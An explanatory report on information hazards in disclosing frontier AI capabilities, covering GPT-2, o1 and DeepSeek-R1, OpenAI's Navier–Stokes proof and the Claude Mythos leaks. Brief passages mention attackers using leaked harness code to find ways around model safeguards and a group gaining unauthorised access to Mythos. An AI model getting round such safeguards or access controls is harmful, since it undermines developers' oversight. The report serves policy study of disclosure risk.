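# Information hazards in sharing AI capability research

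## What an AI developer can reveal, and how it can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers the risks of a developer revealing, deliberately or accidentally, what its models can do or how it built them. Rival companies may speed up their own work, and thieves may learn what to steal. But the same information often helps people who defend computer networks, researchers checking a company's safety claims and scientists building on the work, so withholding it can also do harm. The problem is most serious for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

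These companies make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next word of an enormous amount of text, and after each attempt the training software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make later predictions slightly better. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards the model for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Many recent models also write out their working step by step before they answer, in text called the reasoning trace.

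### Four kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form in which the information travels, and four of the forms recur in disputes about AI.

A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is the file containing a model's weights, since a thief doesn't need to understand how the model works to run it.

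An idea hazard can arise from a general idea, without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom observed that the idea of a fission bomb alone could be enough for someone with the right preparation to work out the rest, and that merely showing something is possible makes imitation more likely. OpenAI gave rivals an idea of this sort in September 2024 when it released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not include the training recipe.

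Attention hazards can arise from material that is already public. An adversary has countless places to look for something valuable or destructive, and hearing which of them is promising saves much of the search. The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, had been on a public list of million-dollar prize problems since 2000. OpenAI started work in September 2026 because of a rumour that somebody had solved two problems on the list.

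With a signalling hazard, the danger lies in what a message gives away about its sender. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that such a warning has two audiences. Defenders learn that they have something to patch, and a competitor learns that Anthropic owns a model good enough to find it. Ding's reasoning holds even for a warning with no performance figures in it, on the assumption that dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects than in less advanced ones. (Anthropic's warning did come with benchmark results, so in that case rivals had less to infer.)

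Bostrom catalogued these harms without estimating how common or serious they are, or weighing them against the benefits of information. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not in itself an argument for keeping it secret.

### Five things a developer can reveal

A company that learns something about a rival's model still has to do more work to build a comparable one, and the amount depends on what it learned.

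The least a developer can reveal is that a result exists. A rival still has to do all the work itself, but it now has reason to think the problem is within reach and can commit people and computers to it with less fear of wasting them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of this. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that a Millennium Prize Problem had been solved. It set a new internal model to work on every open problem on the list, and had a solution about 88 hours after launching the first of its AI agents. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, whose work had prompted the rumour, had in fact settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, so a rival can evidently act on news that is only roughly true. How much OpenAI had heard is disputed, which matters because a rival that also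 knows the method has far less left to do. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI, while the company maintains that it saw none of their work before they published it.

A rival can use test scores to work out how far behind it is, and at what. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and its later model o1 solved 74% at the first attempt. Any competitor could give its own model the same exam and measure the gap. OpenAI also plotted o1's scores against the computing power it had used, and they rose smoothly, which suggested that more spending would bring more improvement. Figures that a company normally keeps internal can reveal even more. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lets researchers forecast how strong a model will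 be after pretraining, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share it. However, a score alone seldom reveals much about how to achieve it.

People in the field call that knowledge algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A rival that had obtained the method before its inventors described it publicly could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The method alone would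 not have given the rival a model to run, and it would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers. A thief with none of these could do little with an insight, except perhaps sell it. Some insights are also visible from outside. For example, an observer can partly infer a new model's architecture from its published benchmark results, or from its outputs and the time it takes to produce them.

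Model outputs are hard to protect because they are what the developer sells. A rival can send a model thousands of questions, collect the answers and train its own model to reproduce them. This process, called distillation, costs a fraction of what it cost to train the original model. It works much better with reasoning traces, because the student model can learn from each step of the solution as well as the result. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote a model's traces so that they still made sense and led to the right answers but taught a student model badly. The student's accuracy fell by up to 61.3%. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a simpler defence that developers of proprietary models often use, which is to omit the trace or show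 only a high-level summary. OpenAI chose to show a summary for o1. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor the unaltered trace for signs of manipulation.

Model weights save a rival the most work today, but they are not necessarily the worst thing for a developer to lose. A rival that has them can run the model at once, or adapt it to new purposes with some further training, without paying for the research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The researchers still regard certain insights as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model, because a copied model stays as it is while a good method can be used to build later generations.

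### Two routes to harm

Disclosure can do harm through ordinary competition, even when nobody breaks a rule. A rival learns where to look, or that it is behind, and responds by racing. It starts a training run earlier, or moves chips and engineers from other projects. Below, "acceleration" means such a decision. Bostrom calls the underlying risk a competitiveness hazard and stresses that it requires no ill will. His example is a job applicant who loses to somebody who knew more.

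It is less obvious who suffers. The developer loses some of its lead, but its customers may benefit from having a second supplier. The harm spreads more widely only if haste makes accidents more likely. Ding assumes that acceleration raises the chance of an industry-wide accident that would hurt both companies, and raises it further when the dangerous capability is real. Readers who doubt this assumption will see the harm as mostly commercial. The RAND team calls it a highly contested question whether the spread of broad improvements in AI is good or bad for society on balance.

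Bostrom also worried about leaders who race ahead, using weapons as his example. If secrets leak faster when the gap between a leader and its pursuer is wider, a country that rushes out a new generation of weapons may gain no lasting lead, and may only move both sides more quickly towards more destructive arms. If AI secrets leak in the same way, a developer that gets far ahead could lose part of its lead without publishing anything.

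The other route is theft, which does involve breaking a law, a contract or a condition of access. Disclosure can help a thief choose a target, because a startling demonstration shows that a particular model or research team is worth targeting. Bostrom warned that conspicuous secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. The thief also has to find what they want to steal. Weights are stored in files on servers, but insights are scattered through code, documents and the memories of staff, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks.

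Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, examine what can leak when a company lets outsiders test a model. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words may be able to reconstruct details of its size and architecture. A tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and that companies can probably contain the risk with technical controls and confidentiality agreements.

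Distillation has features of both routes. The copier may pay for a model's answers like any other customer, and any wrongdoing would be in how it uses them afterwards.

### What openness is good for

Sharing this research also has large benefits. A public warning lets defenders repair software before attackers find the same flaws. Outside testers catch dangerous abilities that a company's own staff have missed, and Charnock and colleagues argue that independent examination gives governments and customers better grounds to trust a safety claim. Science moves faster when researchers publish. The transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, became available to everyone through a public paper. Developers that release their weights let universities and small companies use models they could never afford to train. There is also a democratic argument for disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements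 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents figures on how much of the company's research AI now performs, on the ground that the public and governments need to see what is happening inside the labs. Bostrom, who took the hazards seriously, still allowed that society may invest too little in finding and spreading information, and he noted that secrecy rules have often served the people who administer them.

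Some companies' written policies now acknowledge both the benefits and the risks of disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to publish its models' capabilities "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. The reviewers wanted the company to say more in advance about what it would leave out, since otherwise it decides at its own discretion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, offers a partial solution by letting a third party vouch for details that are too hazardous to publish.

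General principles do not get much further than this. Whether a particular disclosure was wise depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What did the developer reveal? News that a result exists and a copy of the weights call for very different levels of alarm, and a single announcement or leak may contain several kinds of information at once.
2. Who gained from it? Defenders, testers, rivals and thieves may all read the same page.
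3. How much time or money did it save them? The comparison is with what they would have done anyway, which outsiders can rarely observe. Ding concedes, for instance, that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's warning in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.
4. What would withholding it have cost? The bill for secrecy may fall on people who never learn that there was anything to know, such as the users of software that nobody had been warned to patch.

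## Results that rivals reproduced from partial information: GPT-2, o1 and Navier–Stokes

Three episodes involving OpenAI give some idea of how little a capable group needs to know to match another group's result. In 2019, outsiders had a full description of the method behind OpenAI's GPT-2, but not the finished model. In 2024, they had o1's scores and the name of the general technique. In September 2026, OpenAI was the one catching up, and by its own account it had only a rumour to work from.

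| Result | What rivals knew | What they lacked | First match | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Design, size, how OpenAI gathered the training text | Largest model's weights, the text itself, training code | Public copy by two students, August 2019 | Six months |
| o1, September 2024 | Test scores, the use of reinforcement learning | Training recipe, raw reasoning traces | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Four months |
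| Fluid equations, August 2026 | A rumour about two Millennium Prize Problems | The proof and, OpenAI says, the method | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 5 September 2026 | Four days |

Rivals with less information reproduced the results faster, which makes sense given who did the work. Two master's students copied GPT-2, a well-funded company matched o1, and about 10,000 AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. So the dates alone don't show how much a disclosure helped. Judging that also requires knowing what the rival already had and what it would have done without the news.

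### GPT-2: a method without the model

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, which was large for the time. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), described the design and how the company had gathered about eight million documents of training text by following Reddit links that had earned at least three points from users. OpenAI withheld the text, the training code and the larger models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It then released the models in stages while watching for misuse, starting with the 124-million-weight version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November.

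At the end of May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model the same size as the full GPT-2 that could write fake news, which they had built to learn how to detect it. They published the code and, for a while, sent the largest model's weights to researchers who asked by email. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, adapted Grover's code, gathered their own text from Reddit links as OpenAI's paper described, and on 22 August released a full-sized copy of GPT-2 that did about as well as the original on many standard tests. They put the computing cost at around $50,000. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

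Two days before the students' release, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. In November it released its own full-size model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Other developers had already released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release plan to give the field a complete test case.

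The students followed OpenAI's paper to make their copy, and they would have had no reason to make one if OpenAI had released the weights in February. Larger companies hardly needed the paper or that reason. Nvidia described a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion weights in August 2019, and GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up version of a model that OpenAI had published in 2018. The staged release gave outside researchers some months to study the smaller versions before the biggest became freely available, but it did little to preserve OpenAI's lead.

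### GPT-4: the method goes too

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped publishing the method. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* covered exam and benchmark results at length but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method. The report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications". OpenAI also said it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh both against the scientific value of openness. Both were reasons to withhold the details, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

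In the system card, a safety document published with GPT-4, OpenAI worried that the model would set off a race and lower safety standards across the industry. It had asked forecasters what would help, and their suggestions included waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI said the same worry was one reason it had spent eight months on safety research and testing before the launch.

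Rivals caught up anyway. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored higher on most of the common tests than OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. That is the longest gap in any of these episodes, but the details left out of the GPT-4 report probably explain little of it. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they already had relevant experience, and training a model of that size takes a long time and many chips even for people who know how.

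### o1 and DeepSeek-R1: scores without the recipe

When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, outside researchers could see roughly what the company had achieved but had to guess how it had done it. One popular guess was that o1 searched through a tree of possible next steps, much as a chess program does. Another was that OpenAI had rewarded the model for each correct step of its working, a technique the company had described in 2023.

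By 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded by a hedge fund, had put a preview of its reasoning model online. Users could see the model's full reasoning traces. DeepSeek released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

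DeepSeek's researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They first applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and called the result R1-Zero. The model wrote a group of answers to each maths or coding question, and a simple program marked them. For maths, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for coding, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody marked the reasoning itself.

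The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. It takes the answer's mark *r*, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the marks are:

*advantage = (r − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change at once. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it, because the scores are all the same. Earlier methods usually needed a second large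 model to estimate how well the first should be doing. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

R1-Zero's score on the olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own working without having been given examples of this. However, its writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four steps.

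1. The researchers trained the base model on a few thousand worked solutions with readable reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning as before, with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large number of questions and kept about 600,000 good solutions. To these they added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other ordinary tasks, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
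4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed problems that a program could mark with general requests, where other models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the olympiad exam, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, it scored 97.3% to o1's 96.4%. It did worse on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% to o1's 75.7%, and the two were almost level in competitive programming. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000. The base model, which nobody could have obtained from o1's announcement, had cost more than $5 million to train.

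Other groups began using the recipe almost immediately. Within a week, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had used the R1-Zero method to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a public project to rebuild the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt at plain GRPO, on a model with 32 billion weights, scored only 30% on the olympiad exam, while DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same starting model. The team had to make several changes of its own to reach 50%, so a published recipe can evidently leave out much of what makes it work.

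Training on reasoning traces proved quicker than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples from its third step. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on the same exam, far above the 47% from reinforcement learning alone. This supports OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding o1's raw traces.

It is tempting to conclude that o1 caused R1, and the dates fit. But DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. There it had raised a small model's score on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The Allen Institute for AI described its own version of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in November 2024, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported a reasoning model trained along similar lines in the same week as R1. OpenAI's chief research officer,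 Mark Chen, said afterwards that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. (OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its models, which would have been a different sort of shortcut.)

DeepSeek therefore had the main tool before OpenAI announced anything. o1 could add confidence that the tool would keep working with far more computing power and much longer reasoning, and a score to aim at. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to gain from longer reasoning. o1's example may well have persuaded DeepSeek to put more chips and people on the method, but nobody outside the company can say whether it saved two months or a year.

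R1 in turn hurried OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model impressive and said the company would "pull up some releases". In February 2025 OpenAI also began showing users a fuller account of its models' reasoning. By then its secrecy about the general approach had lost most of its value, because DeepSeek had published a method that other competitors could use too. Any company that knows a method can end its secrecy by publishing, and DeepSeek had reasons to want the attention.

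### Navier–Stokes: a rumour and a new model

In the Navier–Stokes case no company had announced anything. The problem asks about a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official wording allows an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is smooth. Most specialists had been looking for a blowup with computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a different approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They added together an infinite series of well-behaved solutions so that the total blew up. The forces added up to something rough, however, so somebody still had to find a version with a smooth force.

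Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge spent about a year on this with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Alpöge was collaborating privately, not on Anthropic's behalf. After that year, the main events took place within about three weeks.

- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge found a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. By 22 August they had a proof that a computer had checked in the language Lean, and they held it back to write it up properly.
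- **28 August:** OpenAI began training a new internal model.
- **1 September:** OpenAI heard the rumour and started work.
- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents finished a proof for Navier–Stokes. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.
- **6 September:** OpenAI contacted the pair, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and learned that their result was for Euler.
- **7 September:** Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster and Alpöge published.
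- **8 September:** OpenAI published its own proof about 12 hours later.

Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". It left credit to be assigned under its own rules, which take time.

OpenAI described in some detail how the agents reached the result. The official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, and C and D require a proof that it can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also set easier problems, including a version of the Euler question with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. This surprised OpenAI, which then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution and let different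 groups try different approaches. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

OpenAI does not deny that the rumour prompted its own attempt. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Altman on rumours about Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too." This is the strongest evidence in any of the three episodes that news of a rival's success changed a company's behaviour.

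The rumour's most likely effect was to bring the attempt forward, and perhaps to make it easier to justify spending so much on it at once. OpenAI also had a new model that it wanted to test, and gives the jump in the model's mathematical ability as its other reason for trying. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems. A model that good would probably have got to Navier–Stokes before long without the rumour. Mathematicians were also expecting the route it took. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published earlier in 2026, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University called Euler the natural path to Navier–Stokes. The decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes came only after the agents had solved the Euler problem.

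### Whether OpenAI heard more than a rumour

Buckmaster alleged that word of the pair's method had reached OpenAI. Almost nobody else was pursuing a smooth force, so even a one-line hint could have saved a rival a lot of searching.

In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) repeats an account that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic that the pair were close to a result, and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about their methods. Woit makes clear that this is hearsay. Altman said that the company had acted on "rumors on the internet", but the earliest public trace Woit could find dated from 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began. The news may therefore have travelled privately, though that would not show what information it contained.

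In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while its Euler proof used totally different means. The similarity, though suspicious, has an innocent explanation. Both teams relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If OpenAI's account is right, the versions with a force were also on its list from the start. A leaked method should also have shown up first in the Euler problem, where Buckmaster and Alpöge had made it work, but OpenAI's agents solved a different version of that problem in a different way.

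TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck also argues his team could not have contributed much to the mathematics, because nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because passing on a hint takes no expertise.

OpenAI's own product, Codex, was another possible channel, since Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into it throughout the project. In its announcement, OpenAI denied having seen the pair's work and said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later it went much further, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*,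 calling it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the mid-August breakthrough, which matters most, but not the earlier months of the collaboration.

None of this establishes that a method leaked, and the differences between the Euler proofs are evidence against a leak. Outsiders could check more if OpenAI released its agents' logs. TNW also asks which Codex plans the pair had used and whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on their data. Any mathematician who uses a company's model on unpublished work is sending drafts to a possible competitor, whatever the company then does with them.

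### What it cost the mathematicians, and what publishing gained

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept quiet about the Euler proof for about two weeks because they wanted it to be readable. Once they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they rushed to publish, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". Going public on 22 August would have secured their credit for Euler earlier. But it would also have given every company with a strong model a worked-out method for smooth forces, so it is far from clear that going public then would have helped them reach Navier–Stokes first.

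In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge effort to finish it first using AI. He warned that mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Willison compared the episode with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unfixed flaw may be enough for somebody to set AI agents looking for it.

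For now, money limits who can respond to a rumour on this scale. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison estimated $15 million by pricing all the text the agents wrote, on every problem they tried, at the rate customers pay for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for somewhat less than half of that text, or about $6.5 million at the same rate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing bill was closer to $1 million.

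Less ambitious research is already much cheaper to pursue this way. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary commercial agents a statement of scope and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, though they estimated that a full review would take months. They do not think aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself, and they point out that anyone with access to the models can now do it. If they are right, keeping quiet about a half-finished idea will matter more as the models improve, because more people will be able to act on a hint.

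Mathematicians have proposed different remedies. Woit wants anyone who publishes a proof made with AI agents to explain exactly how they got it, including the prompts, the dates, and the agents and training data they used. That would make priority disputes much easier to settle, but it would also show other AI companies how to organise thousands of agents, although OpenAI has already described a fair amount of this. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September went further and asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. If that rule had been in force on 1 September, OpenAI could not have used its new model to follow up the rumour. The drawback is that the proof would have come later, or at least from somebody else.

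Other mathematicians have already used the proof. On 27 November, Lei and Ren (2026) gave a self-contained version in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They dropped several stages of OpenAI's construction and replaced an infinite sum of corrections with a finite number of pieces. They also showed that, if the fluid is already moving at the start, an arbitrarily gentle push can make it blow up.

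## Claude Mythos: a leaked draft, a public warning and unauthorised access

Over 12 days in the spring of 2026, five months before the Navier–Stokes rumour, Anthropic's competitors could read a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, then the source code of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and then the official announcement of Mythos with its test results. Anthropic had meant to publish only the official announcement. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted the people who maintain important programs to fix such flaws before attackers had a model as good.

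### The draft announcement

On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The company's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting. Many of the files were unused images and logos, but a much more important one was a draft blog post introducing Mythos, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

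A rival reading the draft could learn that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it belonged to a new tier, larger and more capable than Opus, previously the company's top tier. Anthropic wrote that Mythos got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and called it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company also said that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that organisations defending their own software would get early access.

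An Anthropic spokesperson soon confirmed the gist, calling the model "a step change" and saying that early customers were already testing it. In a statement included in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the company played down the leak, saying that the files had nothing to do with its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. That would have reassured customers, but a competitor deciding when to release its next model had still learned that Anthropic had finished a better one.

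Nolan reports no test scores from the draft, so a rival could tell that it was probably behind but not by how much. The general direction was already clear from earlier announcements. On 6 March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, its developer, rated as high-severity. In February, OpenAI had classed its own GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" in cybersecurity. The draft newly revealed that a larger model had still brought big gains and that Anthropic was already planning to launch it.

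### The source code of Claude Code

Five days later, Anthropic made another mistake while releasing a version of Claude Code. It uploaded the tool's source code to a public software-sharing platform, instead of only the finished program. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

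The files contained the tool's harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use other programs and limits what it may do. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness rather than the model. A competitor could borrow from the design to improve its own coding tool without training anything, which is why Nolan considered this leak potentially more damaging than the draft. The leak was less useful for building a better model. It also wasn't entirely new, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

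Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, found further signs in the code that Anthropic was preparing to launch Mythos, and that the model had a larger context window, meaning that it could take in more text at once. Any rival that had dismissed the draft as marketing copy now had engineering evidence that supported it. Paz was more concerned that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers understand how the company deploys its models and look for ways around the safeguards.

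### The warning

On 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. (Google, another of the partners, trains rival models, so at least one direct competitor could use Mythos itself, if only for security work.)

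Anthropic warned that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it expected other developers to have comparable models before long. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

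Anthropic described in detail only flaws that already had a fix. For many of the others, it published a hash, a short code calculated from the text of its report on the flaw. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the report from the hash, so publishing the hash doesn't help attackers. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches, which proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash.

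The announcement also gave rivals precise scores. DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. It also lists scores of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The full results filled a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling commercially. Anthropic also disclosed that partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens once their free use ran out. A competitor could use these prices to roughly estimate what the model cost to run.

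Credibility is part of the reason the security warning included an olympiad score, which does not help anyone patch a browser. A developer that asks companies to drop other work and repair old code can expect disbelief if it offers no evidence. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) was still complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. A model card also gives outside researchers something to check. But the vulnerability results alone could have supported most of the argument, and the scores in mathematics and general coding were more useful to competitors and potential customers than to defenders.

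After all three disclosures, a rival still had neither the weights nor the training method. It would have had to train an equivalent model itself, as DeepSeek had done after o1.

### Unauthorised access

On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents its reporters had seen. The group had used the model regularly in the meantime. Details exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models, reportedly helped the group get in, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

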